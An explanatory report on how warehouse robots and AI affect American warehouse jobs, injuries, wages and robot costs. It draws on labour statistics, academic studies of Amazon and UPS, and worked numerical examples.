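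A token tax would have little effect on most of today's warehouse robots, because a machine that carries shelves along a marked floor hardly needs a large AI model. It would matter more for robotic arms that use such models to recognise and grip unfamiliar products, though how much more would depend on whether the tax covered models that run on the robot itself.

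## Has automation reduced the number of warehouse jobs?

American warehouses employed about 1.84 million people in October 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *All Employees, Warehousing and Storage*. That is almost two and a half times as many as in 2014, when Amazon had only 15,000 robots. Because online shopping was growing too, the increase doesn't show whether robots create jobs or reduce them, as the case for a robot tax assumes. Answering that would require knowing how many people warehouses would employ without robots.

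### How jobs can rise while each item takes less work

Three quantities determine the number of jobs:

jobs = items handled × hours of work per item / hours per worker

By definition, the hours worked in a warehouse equal the number of items handled times the hours per item. Robots usually lower the hours per item, but jobs still rise if the number of items grows fast enough.

Suppose a company handles 100 million items a year, each item takes three minutes of work, and each person works 2,000 hours a year. Robots later cut the work to two minutes an item, and the company's volume doubles. Without robots, its volume would have grown a little less.

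| | Items a year | Minutes of work per item | Jobs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At the start | 100 million | 3 | 2,500 |
| Later, with robots | 200 million | 2 | 3,333 |
| Later, without robots | 180 million | 3 | 4,500 |

The company employs 833 more people than before, but 1,167 fewer than it would have without robots. The company and its critics would both be right if it said it had added jobs and they said robots had reduced employment.

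The loss combines two opposing effects. The **displacement effect** is the fall in demand for labour when machines take over tasks. At 180 million items, saving a minute on each removes 1,500 jobs. The **productivity effect** is the rise in demand for labour when lower costs increase sales. Here sales rise by 20 million items, which need 333 workers. Robots can also create new tasks, such as repairing them and clearing jams. If those tasks employed 100 people, the net loss would shrink to 1,067 jobs.

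In a warehouse, the productivity effect is likely to be small because picking and packing make up only a small part of what customers pay. Let s be warehouse labour's share of the price, x the fraction of that labour that robots save, and e the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. If the company passes on the whole saving and the robots cost nothing, then:

jobs afterwards / jobs before = (1 − x) × (1 + e × s × x)

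Jobs stay the same only if e, the percentage rise in sales for each 1% cut in price, equals 1 / (s × (1 − x)), where s is labour's share of the price and x is the share of labour that robots save. All warehouse costs came to 5.7% of sales at Ocado Retail, so 5% is a reasonable guess for s. If robots save a third of the labour, the price falls by 1.7%, and sales would have to rise by 50% to keep everyone employed. For that to happen, e would have to be 30, which is far higher than is likely. Faster delivery may attract more orders than lower prices do, and one company can take customers from its rivals, but neither seems likely to raise sales by half across a whole industry.

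### Why barely profitable robots are the worst for jobs

Acemoglu and Restrepo, who linked ageing to robot adoption, also developed a more general version of this argument. In their model, described in *Robots and Jobs* (2020), making a product requires many tasks in fixed proportions. Robots can do a share θ of the tasks and people do the rest. If robots become able to do a little more, dθ, the change in an industry's employment is:

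proportional change in jobs = −dθ / (1 − θ) + productivity effect + composition effect

The composition effect arises because industries that automate become cheaper and grow by taking business from others, which raises demand for people in the tasks robots can't do.

The displacement term grows as automation advances. If a warehouse has ten equally long tasks and robots do two of them, automating one more removes an eighth of the remaining work. If robots already do eight, automating one more removes half. A late step in automation, such as a robotic arm that can pick almost anything, could therefore eliminate a larger share of the remaining jobs than shelf-carrying robots did.

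In the model, how much cheaper a robot is than a person changes the productivity effect but not the displacement effect. The UPS truck unloader saves about 1% of the labour cost it replaces if it works 3,600 hours a year, and 41% if it works 6,000. It displaces workers in both cases, but at 3,600 hours it saves too little to lower prices or increase sales much.

### American warehouse jobs since 1992

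The three-part formula also applies to the whole American warehousing industry. The table uses the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment for Transportation and Warehousing*, along with its series on labour productivity and hours worked. Output is productivity multiplied by hours.

| Change over the period | 1992 to 2014 | 2014 to 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Output | × 3.69 | × 1.21 |
| Hours of work per unit of output | × 0.50 | × 2.00 |
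| Hours per job | × 0.99 | × 0.99 |
| Jobs | × 1.84 | × 2.46 |

Between 1992 and 2014, warehouses halved the labour needed for each unit of output, but output grew so much that jobs rose from 411,100 to 757,900. Conveyors, scanners and software presumably caused most of the fall in labour per unit, since few warehouses had mobile robots before 2012.

The official figures after 2014 look strange. They imply that the same output took twice as much labour in 2024 as in 2014, although Amazon's robot fleet grew at least fiftyfold in that time. Annual hours per job hardly changed and were about 1,950 in 2024, so a shift to part-time work can't explain the increase.

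Much of the explanation is probably that the work warehouses do has changed. *Other voices blame ecommerce for declining warehouse productivity*, a guest column in Logistics Management, points out that picking and shipping 25 pieces to individual customers takes more labour than sending one case of 25 to a shop. The official productivity measure doesn't fully allow for this, so productivity appears to fall as online orders increase.

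Measured productivity can fall even when robots speed up the work, if more goods leave the warehouse as single pieces. In an invented example, picking a case of 25 pieces takes 20 seconds, and picking 25 pieces one by one takes 300 seconds. If 5% of goods leave as single pieces, the average is 34 seconds per 25 pieces. If online orders then raise that share to 15% and robots halve the time for single pieces, the average rises to 39.5 seconds and measured productivity falls by 14%. Without the robots, the average would have been 62 seconds.

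Warehouse output is also hard to measure. Goods often pass through several buildings without changing owner, so the work done in each has no market price. *Checking the count* (2026), a report by the consultancy Oxford Economics, argues that official statistics have missed much of the industry's transformation. The official value of warehouse output grew by only 63% between 2013 and 2023, from $110 billion to $180 billion, before adjusting for inflation.

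Oxford Economics found that nearly 900,000 of the roughly 1.15 million jobs added between 2014 and 2024 were in warehouses with more than 1,000 workers. Large warehouses are also the most likely to have robots, so the parts of the industry that probably automated most also hired most. This pattern fits rapid growth in online orders much better than the idea that robots cause hiring.

### Jobs that moved from shops

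Some of the growth in warehouse jobs replaced work elsewhere. Wolf Street's *Where Are the Jobs?* (2026) explains that the American government assigns each job to an industry by the main activity at its location, so a job at an Amazon fulfilment centre counts as transport and warehousing, not retail. The National Academies, which advise the government on science, have noted that this method separates activities that large retailers increasingly combine.

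Adding retail to transport and warehousing gives a better idea of how much labour it takes to sell goods. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Expanded Retail Sector*, hours worked in retail fell by 8.7% between 2007 and 2022, while hours in transport and warehousing rose by 35.1%. Combined hours rose by only about 4%.

Retail output per hour grew by 2.61% a year between 2007 and 2019. Including all the hours worked in transport and warehousing lowers growth to 1.98% a year, which still means that output per hour was about 27% higher in 2019 than in 2007. The true growth rate is probably between the two, since transport also includes airlines and other businesses that have little to do with retail. The labour needed to get a product to a customer was therefore falling even as warehouse productivity appeared to collapse. Robots could account for only part of this fall in labour, because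 shops also introduced self-checkout and better software.

Warehouse staff also took over work that customers used to do unpaid. Mandel (2020), an economist at the Progressive Policy Institute, found that the time Americans spent shopping for things other than groceries and petrol fell by 27% per person between 2007 and 2018, which saved shoppers 10.5 billion hours in 2018. Warehouse workers worked about 2.3 billion hours that year, based on the official series. Not all of the saved time was due to online shopping, but the comparison suggests that an hour of a picker's work can replace several hours that customers would have spent in shops. Official productivity figures include the picker's time but not the customers' unpaid time.

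### The small decline since 2022

Warehouse employment averaged 1.92 million in 2022 and has since fallen by about 4%. Official figures suggest the cause was a lack of work rather than automation, although Amazon's robot fleet roughly doubled between 2022 and mid-2025. Output fell by 8.4% between 2022 and 2024 while hours fell by only 1.9%, so labour per unit of output rose. Those figures have the flaws described above, but a trade press article, Transport Topics' *Transportation Jobs Fall as Broader Labor Market Cools* (2025), similarly linked that year's job losses in warehousing and courier firms to weaker freight and online sales. Many companies had also hired heavily during the pandemic.

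Warehouse employment was almost flat from July to October 2026, at about 1.84 million. If online sales are still growing, as forecasts for the holiday season suggest, sales per warehouse worker are rising. Automation may be the reason, but firms may also be making better use of staff they hired during the pandemic.

Robots could have kept many warehouse jobs from being created without causing a visible fall in employment. Suppose half of today's warehouse workers were in buildings where robots had cut labour by 25%, the figure in Amazon's leaked documents for its most advanced site. Without the robots, those buildings would need about 307,000 more people, equal to a sixth of the industry's current workforce. This is probably an overestimate, because few buildings are that advanced and some orders would not exist without fast, cheap delivery. Even this estimate is much smaller than the 1.1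 million jobs the industry has added since 2014.

### Amazon's workforce and its robots

Amazon also grew while it automated. Its American workforce rose from 74,000 in 2009 to 1.1 million in October 2022, according to *The Local Economic Impacts of Amazon*, a 2025 doctoral dissertation by the economist Evan Cunningham. Over roughly the same period, the company went from 17 warehouses to more than 1,200 and from no robots to more than 520,000. The robots didn't stop Amazon from hiring while it was expanding that fast.

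More recently, Amazon's worldwide headcount stayed at about 1.6 million between the end of 2021 and the end of 2025, while its robot fleet roughly tripled, from about one robot for every five employees to about three for every five. The ratio in warehouses must be higher, since the headcount includes office staff and drivers.

Amazon's parcels per employee rose much faster than robots could explain. The Wall Street Journal calculated in 2025 that Amazon shipped about 3,870 parcels itself for each employee, compared with about 175 in 2015. Most of that 22-fold increase must come from Amazon taking over deliveries that UPS, the postal service and other carriers used to make. In 2015 its workers packed many parcels that the measure left out because another company delivered them. Many of the drivers who now deliver for Amazon work for contractors, so the measure includes their parcels but doesn't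 count them as employees.

A more useful measure would be the number of items a fulfilment centre handles per hour of work before and after Amazon installs robots. Amazon must have these figures for hundreds of buildings, and presumably based its leaked projections of avoided hiring on them.

### What industrial robots did to local employment

The best-known estimate of robots' effect on jobs comes from factories. Acemoglu and Restrepo compared American commuting zones, areas within which most people both live and work, from 1990 to 2007. They calculated each area's exposure to robots from its initial mix of industries and the spread of robots in each one, so an area full of car plants had high exposure and one full of offices had almost none.

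American firms might have bought robots because of local problems that also eliminated jobs. To reduce the risk of attributing those losses to robots, Acemoglu and Restrepo measured the spread of robots in European countries that were ahead of the United States in adopting them. A car-making area then counts as exposed because robots had become good at making cars, regardless of what was happening to its own factories.

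"Robots and Jobs: Evidence from US Labor Markets" estimates that one more robot per thousand workers lowers the share of the US population in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%. That is about 3.3 fewer jobs nationally for each robot. The area where the robot is installed loses about six jobs, partly because workers who earn less spend less at local businesses. The national loss is smaller because people elsewhere benefit from cheaper goods and the profits that robots generate.

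Several checks support the result. The areas most exposed to robots had no unusual trends between 1970 and 1990, before robots spread quickly, and the result doesn't depend on the car industry. Other kinds of equipment had no similar negative effect, which fits the idea that robots differ from other machines because they take over tasks. But the national figure depends on the model's assumptions about trade between areas, so it is less certain than the local figure.

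The estimate of 3.3 jobs lost per robot doesn't apply to warehouses. Car, electronics, plastics, chemical and metal factories used about 70% of the robots, and the data end five years before Amazon bought Kiva. The data also exclude conveyors and cranes, which replaced much of the walking and carrying in warehouses. At that rate, Amazon's million robots would have eliminated 3.3 million jobs, far more than the American warehousing industry has. Some of those robots are abroad, but the main problem is that an industrial robot and a small machine that carries shelves replace very different amounts of labour.

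### Firms that buy robots can grow while jobs disappear

Studies that compare firms often find that robots increase employment at the firms that adopt them. *Robots and Firms* (Koch, Manuylov and Smolka, 2021) followed Spanish manufacturers and found that adopters increased employment by about 10%, while non-adopters lost jobs. *Competing with Robots* (Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo, 2020) found that French firms that bought robots grew, but their rivals shrank, and employment in the industry as a whole fell.

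An example with two warehouse companies shows how both findings can be true. Each starts with 1,000 workers and handles 50 million items a year. One buys robots, cuts its labour per item by a third, and wins 30 million items from the other.

| | Items after automation | Workers after automation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Company with robots | 80 million | 1,067 |
| Company without robots | 20 million | 400 |
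| Both together | 100 million | 1,467 |

The company with robots has grown by 7%. Comparing it only with its rival would suggest that robots are good for jobs, even though the two companies together have lost 27% of their workers. Firms that expect to grow are also more likely to buy robots, which biases the comparison further in favor of robots.

The same problem affects any claim about jobs at Amazon. If robots helped Amazon take orders from other retailers, some of the displaced workers never worked at Amazon, and their lost jobs would not appear in its payroll.

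### What happens when a warehouse opens

Other studies measure how an area changes when Amazon opens a building, whether or not it uses robots. They count every job in the building as new, even if a conventional warehouse would have employed more people, as Amazon's documents suggest for Shreveport.

The Economic Policy Institute (2018) studied 1,161 American counties from 2001 to 2015, including 34 where Amazon had opened fulfilment centres. Two years after an opening, a county had about 30% more warehouse jobs, or roughly 1,300, but no detectable increase in total private employment. The institute suggests that losses in other industries offset the new jobs, or that the gain was too small to detect. The second explanation is plausible because warehouses provided only about 1% of private jobs in these counties before the opening. A 30% increase therefore adds just 0.3% to the total, which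 ordinary ups and downs in a county's economy could easily hide.

Cunningham found a much larger effect in big metropolitan areas between 2009 and 2019. Amazon's arrival raised the ratio of jobs to working-age adults by 1.0 percentage point and average wages by 0.7%. Employment shifted from retail and wholesale trade to warehousing and to services such as information and finance. Younger workers drove the shift, and most of the gains went to people without a degree.

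In a metropolitan area with a million working-age adults, a gain of one percentage point means 10,000 jobs, several times the staff of a typical fulfilment centre. Amazon often opened several buildings in the same area, and their workers' spending supports other jobs, but it is hard to see why warehouses would attract jobs in finance. Amazon may have chosen areas that were about to grow anyway, and statistical checks can reduce that possibility but not rule it out. Cunningham also describes a 2022 study by Pathania and Netessine, who were affiliated with Amazon and could use internal data to account for how the company picks its sites. They found a gain of 0.2 to 0.9 percentage points at county level.

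*Creative Destruction?* (Chava, Oettl and colleagues, 2023) examines how new fulfilment centres affect competing shops. It combines payroll records for 2.6 million retail workers with the opening dates of centres belonging to a large unnamed online retailer, evidently Amazon. After a centre opened, retail workers in nearby counties earned 2.4% less, mainly because they worked fewer hours. Sales at nearby shops fell by 4% and employment by 2.1%, and more shops closed. The retail losses extended about 100 miles from the centre. Jobs in transport and warehousing increased in the county where the centre opened.

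The results for Italy are the most negative. Tramontano, Cirillo and Guarascio (2025), in *How Amazon Shapes Local Labour Markets*, used tax records to study 37 Amazon openings between 2015 and 2022. Four years after an opening, employment in the surrounding municipalities was about 3.6% lower than it would otherwise have been, and wages were about 3.3% lower. Delivery stations near cities accounted for most of the decline. Around fulfilment centres, the number of people on low incomes rose and the number earning more than €55,000 fell.

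### Why these studies disagree

Much of the disagreement arises because the studies count different jobs. Every American study that reports on warehouse jobs finds an increase, while Chava and colleagues find that shops lose work. The remaining dispute is about the net change in jobs. The gain and the loss are each small compared with the local economy, so a modest error in either can turn a net gain into a net loss, or the reverse.

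The type of building also matters. A fulfilment centre hires a thousand or more people at one site and sends goods over a wide area, so many of the shops that lose customers to it are elsewhere. A delivery station employs far fewer people and speeds up deliveries in a city full of shops. This could explain why Italian areas with delivery stations did worse, and why an American study of fulfilment centres might find a gain.

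The choice of comparison area can also lead a study to overstate the number of jobs a warehouse adds. Suppose a county gains 1,300 warehouse jobs and loses 600 shop jobs, while a neighbouring county without a warehouse also loses 600 shop jobs because its residents now order online. Comparing the two counties gives a gain of 1,300 jobs, although together they have gained only 100. Chava and colleagues found losses up to 100 miles away, so this is a risk for studies that use nearby counties for comparison. Using distant counties reduces the risk, but they may differ in other ways, and their residents shop online too.

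To isolate the effect of robots, a study would have to compare similar warehouses that automated at different times and also track their competitors. Studies of warehouse openings can't isolate it, because every opening adds capacity, jobs and faster delivery at the same time as any robots.

### UPS: fewer parcels and more machines at once

UPS has cut many jobs while automating, but it was also handling fewer parcels. In July 2026 its finance chief, Brian Dykes, said UPS would eliminate nearly 78,000 operational positions and 50 million hours of work over 2025 and 2026, Supply Chain Dive reported. During the same period UPS reduced its deliveries for Amazon by about two million parcels a day. It also installed automated sorting in 57 buildings in 2025, according to FreightWaves' *UPS sees higher profits in 2026 from network, Amazon downsizing* (2026).

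UPS cut 78,000 positions but only about 25,000 full-time years of work. The 50 million hours it eliminated average about 640 per position, less than a third of a full-time year. Many of the positions were probably part-time, and 15,000 of the 48,000 that UPS cut in 2025 were seasonal. Some were also cut late in the period, so few of their hours count toward the total.

A rough calculation suggests that the missing parcels could explain nearly all of it. If UPS gradually gave up one million Amazon parcels a day during 2025 and another million by the middle of 2026, it would handle about 560 million fewer parcels by the end of 2026, assuming 250 working days a year. The 50 million hours would then equal a little over five minutes per parcel, which seems plausible for unloading, sorting, loading and delivery. Dykes also described the positions as "associated with that volume".

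Automation could account for a smaller part. UPS said machines handled 337 million more packages because of its shift towards automated buildings. If they saved a full minute of labour on each package, that would be 5.6 million hours, or 11% of the cut. They may save less, since workers probably handle each parcel for only a few minutes inside a building.

The effects of the two causes also depend on each other. Losing parcels allowed UPS to close conventional buildings, and automated hubs allowed it to move the remaining parcels elsewhere without slowing deliveries. Without the hubs, UPS might have kept more of the old buildings open even after losing the parcels. If Amazon's parcels had stayed, the same machines might have handled them with few job losses. No calculation can therefore divide the closures neatly between automation and lost business.

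It is unclear how many of the jobs UPS cut were in warehouses, because FreightWaves gives a combined figure of 34,000 warehouse and driver positions cut in 2025. UPS offered drivers voluntary buyouts. The government also probably counts most UPS sorting hubs as courier businesses, in which case these losses would hardly affect the official number of warehouse jobs.

Some of the work has also moved from UPS to Amazon, which presumably now delivers many of the parcels that UPS gave up.

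## How does automation change the jobs that remain?

The people who still pick, stow and sort in an automated warehouse work beside equipment that costs the firm the same whether or not they keep it busy, so the firm has a new reason to care how fast they work.

### Why idle time costs more beside a machine

When a picker stops for a minute in a traditional warehouse, the employer loses a minute's pay, or 50 cents at a loaded wage of $30 an hour. The loss is larger at a station supplied by robots because the equipment sits idle too. If the station's share of the robots, shelves and software costs as much as the UPS truck unloader, $106,600 a year, the equipment costs about $18 an hour over three weekday shifts, and a lost minute costs 80 cents. On a single shift the equipment costs $53 an hour, and a lost minute costs $1.39.

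If W is the loaded wage, K the hourly cost of the equipment and r the number of items the picker handles in an hour, then:

cost per item = (W + K) / r

Raising the pace from 250 to 300 items an hour saves 2 cents an item if labour is the only cost, and 3.2 cents if equipment costs another $18 an hour.

This overstates the cost of a slow picker on a quiet afternoon, when some of the robots would have stood idle anyway. The firm has more reason to push for speed when stations are scarce. A building that must pick 30,000 items an hour at its busiest needs 100 stations if each person picks 300 an hour, and 120 if each picks 250. The extra 20 stations cost about $2.1 million a year, including the months when nobody uses them. The firm therefore gains most from a fast pace in the weeks around Christmas.

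Higher pay is one way to get workers to work faster. In Emanuel and Harrington's study, a $1 raise increased the number of boxes workers moved per hour by 5.7%. That extra work is worth about $1.70 an hour if labour is the only cost, and about $2.70 if equipment is included. Expensive machines therefore strengthen the case for higher pay, but also for strict quotas, which don't raise the wage bill but may lead to more injuries and resignations.

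### Faster picking without faster hands

According to BTW Media, software controls the queue of work at stations where robots bring shelves to workers. Carrier Management (2020) reports that the investigative newsroom Reveal found Amazon expected workers to pick about 100 items an hour in traditional warehouses and as many as 400 in robotic ones.

A picker who spends 9 seconds handling each item and 27 seconds walking to it picks 100 items an hour. If robots eliminate the walking, the same picker can pick 400 an hour without moving their hands any faster. But their arms then make four times as many movements an hour and lose the rest that walking gave them.

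Newer machines may go further in this direction. The Independent reports that a person can work three times as quickly with Vulcan, Amazon's robotic arm with a sense of touch. Vulcan takes items from the top and bottom of the shelves, which spares workers ladders and awkward bending. Their remaining reaches are easier, but they could have to make many more of them per hour.

### What robots did to injuries at 141 Amazon warehouses

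Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran (2025), in *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory*, tested for this trade-off in injuries. They used yearly records from 141 Amazon fulfilment centres between 2016 and 2020, some with robots and some without. Robots were associated with 40% fewer severe injuries (those that made a worker miss days of work) and 77% more non-severe injuries, such as strains that didn't stop the worker coming in.

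On these estimates, robots increase total injuries unless severe injuries were initially at least 1.9 times as common as non-severe ones.

Burtch and colleagues' explanation is that robots take over the heavy lifting and long walks, which cause many of the serious accidents, while people repeat the remaining tasks more often and at a faster pace. To test the second part, they looked at busy periods such as Black Friday and Amazon's Prime Day sale. If pace causes the extra injuries, sprains and strains should rise more than cuts and fractures in those periods, and the difference should be larger in robotic buildings. Invented numbers show how the comparison works:

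| Injuries per 10,000 workers | Normal week | Busy week | Rise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robotic building, sprains and strains | 20 | 35 | 15 |
| Robotic building, other injuries | 20 | 25 | 5 |
| Conventional building, sprains and strains | 20 | 28 | 8 |
| Conventional building, other injuries | 20 | 25 | 5 |

Sprains and strains rise by 10 more than other injuries in the robotic building and by 3 more in the conventional one. Factors that affect all injuries equally, such as inexperienced holiday staff, can't explain the difference of 7, and neither can factors that affect both buildings equally. Burtch and colleagues found a larger relative increase in sprains and strains at the robotic buildings.

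George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn't made workers safer* (2025) draws on thousands of online posts by Amazon warehouse workers. People at robotic sites called the work "not physically exhausting" and better than at older buildings. But some reported targets two to three times as high as at those buildings, and the repetition led some to burn out and others to "zone out". People who post about their jobs may not be typical, so the posts are better evidence of how the pace affects workers than of how many it affects.

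### How far the study can be trusted

Amazon chose which buildings got robots, so those buildings may differ in other ways, such as age, size or the experience of their staff. But general differences like these would probably push both types of injury in the same direction, and in the study the two types moved in opposite directions.

The definition of severity is a bigger problem. If a manager gives someone with a sprained wrist lighter duties instead of sending them home, the injury counts as non-severe. If robotic warehouses had more light work to offer, part of the 40% fall in severe injuries and the 77% rise in non-severe ones could come from classifying similar injuries differently.

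The data also end in 2020, when Amazon's robots mostly carried shelves, so they offer little evidence about later robotic arms such as Robin and Vulcan. Because many workers stayed only months, damage that builds up over years may have appeared after they left. Greenwood and his colleagues plan to study longer periods and other industries.

Leif Jentoft, a co-founder of RightHand Robotics, which makes a robotic picking arm, disputes that the machines are to blame. He told Supply Chain Dive that the pressure comes from "the urgency of the customer experience", meaning fast delivery. The busy-period result suggests that fast delivery is not the full explanation, because conventional buildings had to meet Amazon's delivery promises in the same weeks. But Amazon may have sent more of the extra orders to its robotic buildings, in which case the delivery promises would explain part of the difference.

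Greenwood thinks the robots themselves matter. He told *Ars Technica* that most automation in the past century took risky tasks away from workers, whereas these machines work close to them, and "the robot has the ability to dictate the pace of work" (quoted in Wilkins, 2026, *Amazon Has Now Deployed Over 1 Million Robots*). A firm still decides how many items an hour it expects, so another company could run the same robots with lower quotas and get different results.

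### Why the unions count more serious injuries

The Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of American unions, has argued that robots made Amazon's warehouses more dangerous. Using Amazon's official filings, it counted 7.9 serious injuries per 100 workers at robotic sites in 2019, a rate 54% higher than at other sites, according to the labour-law blog OnLabor. The center's *Amazon's 'Safe' New Robot Won't Fix Its Worker Injury Problem* cites company records from 2016 to 2019 that show the same pattern, and attributes it to higher quotas.

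This can be consistent with the 40% fall in severe injuries because the coalition counts an injury as serious if the worker either misses work or moves to lighter duties. Suppose a conventional building has 2 injuries per 100 workers that lead to missed days and 3 that lead to lighter duties. Applying Burtch and colleagues' percentages gives 1.2 and 5.3. Serious injuries as the coalition defines them rise by 30%, from 5 to 6.5, even though severe injuries as the study defines them fall by 40%.

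The coalition also surveyed nearly 1,000 Amazon workers online in February 2021, and the workers said robots had sped up the work, according to IT之家's *亚马逊“机器人员工”数量突破100万台，人类员工数量超150万人* (2026). Workers who felt rushed were probably more likely to answer the survey.

### Amazon's figures and the official ones

Amazon reports that its robotic sites had lower injury rates than its other sites in 2022, both for recordable injuries, which employers must log by law, and for injuries that caused workers to miss work. The lower recordable rate conflicts with the study unless severe injuries were very common in conventional buildings. One possible explanation is that Amazon made robotic sites safer after 2020. Its non-robotic group may also include delivery stations or buildings for bulky goods, where the lifting is heavier.

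Amazon dismisses its critics' findings as flawed and based on old data. It says its worldwide recordable injury rate has fallen by 43% since 2019, and its rate of injuries that led to time off work by 70%, according to InternetUA's *Amazon нарощує парк роботів і планує подвоїти кількість роботизованих рук* (2026). If injuries that led to time off work made up between 30% and 50% of the total in 2019, the rate of all other recordable injuries fell by roughly 16% to 31%, whereas the study associates robots with a rise in minor injuries.

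But these are company-wide averages, and Amazon changed much besides its robots in those years. Proteus, the cart-hauling robot, works at too few sites to have contributed much to the 43% fall, though *Amazon’s HR Leader On How Robots Will Work With Humans* (Koetsier, 2026) links the fall partly to it.

Official injury figures for the industry don't separate robotic warehouses from others. OHS Online's *Robotic Solutions for the Three D's* (2026) gives Labor Department rates of 5.5 injuries per 100 workers in warehousing and 2.7 across private industry, which are probably several years old. The National Employment Law Project (NELP, 2024) also puts the warehouse rate at twice the average. Comparisons between companies are less reliable because companies may record injuries differently. Amazon told Fortune in 2019 that it records them more fully than its rivals. This problem does not affect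 comparisons between Amazon's own buildings.

Extending the same study beyond 2020 would provide the most useful new evidence. Researchers could do this because large American warehouses report injury totals for each building to the workplace safety regulator.

### Tracy, California

Business Insider visited Amazon's warehouse in Tracy, where hundreds of robots move goods, sort parcels and haul carts. The warehouse employs more than 3,000 people, up from about 1,000 when it opened in 2023, according to *Robotar dominerar på Amazons lagergolv* (Stenlund, 2026). Amazon attributes the growth to demand. New warehouses also start with few staff and few orders, so the increase is weak evidence of how robots affect employment.

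The manager, Mohammed Khan, estimates that one Robin arm does the sorting work of two to seven people. Workers now watch the machines, clear stoppages and check that the robots handle goods correctly. They also deal with damaged products, wrong labels and items with missing information. They load the trailers too, a job that Amazon also hopes to automate.

Watching robots takes far fewer people than sorting did. By Khan's estimate, two dozen Robin arms, about the number at Wilmington, would replace 48 to 168 sorters. If one person can look after five arms, as Pickle's chief executive estimated for his truck unloaders, the two dozen arms would need about five attendants. At most one sorter in ten could get one of those jobs, and the others would have to find other work in the building or leave. Growth has made it easier for sorters to find other work at Tracy than it would be in a warehouse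 with steady orders.

In 2014 Amazon already had 3,000 shelf-carrying robots in another Tracy building, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Amazon robots speed customer orders but may lead to fewer workers* (2014). OnLabor reports that serious injuries in Tracy nearly quadrupled after robots arrived. That figure predates the 2023 building, for which there seems to be no published injury comparison.

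Supervisors' work is changing as well. An AI scheduling system at Amazon was reportedly unsuccessful and caused trouble with managers (Fadilpasic, 2026, *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem*). Khan could not predict whether robots would eventually replace warehouse jobs, including his own (IBTimes UK, 2026, *'Who Knows?'*).

### How many workers can become technicians?

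Amazon presents robot maintenance as the way for warehouse staff to advance. When it introduced its Vulcan robot, chief executive Andy Jassy wrote that the robot would create opportunities for workers "to grow their skills in robotics maintenance", according to BusinessGhana's *Amazon offers peek at new human jobs*. Some workers do move into robotics work. Aaron Martin, who stocked bins in an Amazon warehouse four years earlier, now demonstrates robots at the company's site near Boston, according to 41NBC's *Inside Amazon’s robot-powered future*.

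Technicians earn more than ordinary warehouse workers. At Amazon's Shreveport warehouse, more than 160 technicians earned at least $24.45 an hour in 2025, while ordinary pay started at $19.50, The New York Times reported that October. The $4.95 difference comes to about $9,900 over a full-time year. Part of it may reflect experience, because $19.50 is starting pay, and Amazon's average pay has since reached nearly $24.

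Technicians were about 8% of the building's roughly 2,000 staff, so few of the other workers can expect to become technicians. If a quarter of the technicians left each year and Amazon filled every vacancy from the warehouse floor, 40 workers a year would be promoted. At the sector's 48% turnover, about 880 of the other workers would leave in the same year, or 22 for each new technician. At Amazon's turnover before the pandemic, the number would be closer to 70. Workers' actual chances are probably lower, since Amazon can also hire people who already have the training.

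Robots add some skilled jobs, but not many. Stenlund reports that Amazon's newer sites have about 30% more skilled jobs in areas such as engineering and maintenance. If that applies to Shreveport's technicians, a conventional building would have about 123 of them, so the robots added about 37. Amazon estimates that the robots also removed the need for hundreds of ordinary jobs there.

Even if each of the 40 sites Amazon planned to build on Shreveport's model employed 160 technicians, the total would be 6,400, or about 0.5% of the company's American workforce.

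## How does better AI change the cost of a robot?

The cost of Shreveport's robots includes the machines, the work of fitting them to the building, the software that controls them and the technicians who keep them running. Better AI can lower some of these costs a great deal and others hardly at all.

### Hardware, site engineering, software and human help

Hardware is the arm, gripper, motors and sensors, plus their yearly upkeep. Site engineering is the work of fitting the robot to one building, such as installing safety barriers, changing the layout and programming. Software is the cost of developing and updating the programs that find objects and plan movements. The buyer pays for it in the robot's price or as a yearly fee. Human help is the time people spend watching the robot, clearing stoppages and handling what it can't.

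In a hypothetical example, a picking arm costs $120,000 and fitting it to one building costs another $80,000, both spread over seven years at 10% interest. Upkeep is 15% of the arm's price, the software costs $10,000 a year, and one person paid $30 an hour looks after five arms. The arm works as fast as a person and runs three shifts each weekday, or 6,000 hours a year. With better AI, fitting the arm to the building costs only $20,000 and one person looks after twenty arms, but the software costs $15,000 a year.

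| Cost per year | Today | With better AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hardware and upkeep | $42,600 | $42,600 |
| Site engineering | $16,400 | $4,100 |
| Software | $10,000 | $15,000 |
| Human help | $36,000 | $9,000 |
| Total | $105,000 | $70,700 |
| Break-even hours | 2,880 | 2,170 |

The same arm now costs a third less per year. A busy warehouse would have bought it anyway, since paying a worker for the same hours costs $180,000. The change matters more in a quieter building, because the break-even point is now only a little above one weekday shift. The savings would be about as large for the UPS truck unloader. With $100,000 of installation and a fifth of a worker's time, it breaks even at about 5,300 hours a year, and the same two improvements would lower that to about 3,900.

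### What AI can make cheaper

Early factory robots followed fixed paths and could not adjust when a part arrived in a different position, so engineers had to control the position of everything around the robot and reprogram it for each new job (Gaba, Rana and colleagues, *A Comprehensive Review of Generative Physical Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Newer robots often use a **robot foundation model**, a large AI model trained on data from many robots and tasks and then adapted to a particular job. Pickle's truck unloaders use adapted pretrained models and several smaller models, and MIT News reports that the robots can find their way around an unfamiliar building on the first day. The arm is a standard industrial one from the German manufacturer KUKA, so much of what is new about the machine is its software.

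AI does less to reduce the cost of the physical side of site engineering. A truck unloader needs a powered conveyor behind it no matter how good its software is. Gaba and colleagues still count integration costs among the obstacles to wider use.

Better AI also lets a robot handle more kinds of goods. On a three-shift dock, a truck unloader that can handle 60% of the boxes barely breaks even. If new software raised that share to 90%, the unloader would save the firm $55,400 a year.

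Amazon said in 2025 that Vulcan, its robot arm with a sense of touch, could pick and stow about 75% of the types of item in its fulfilment centres. The share of the work it could do may be higher or lower, because some types sell far more than others. People still have to handle the remaining types, and if they work at separate stations, Amazon pays for those stations too.

The largest gain may come from making robots easier to move to other work. Suppose a logistics company buys the UPS robot for a three-year contract. If the company can then retrain the robot for another dock for $30,000 and use it there for its remaining four years, the first contract has to cover only about $115,700 a year instead of $165,600. The break-even point falls from 5,520 hours a year to about 3,860. General-purpose software therefore makes the investment less irreversible, as long as the hardware suits the new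 job. For example, better software won't make an arm with a suction gripper for boxes good at folding clothes.

### When computer vision is cheaper than a worker

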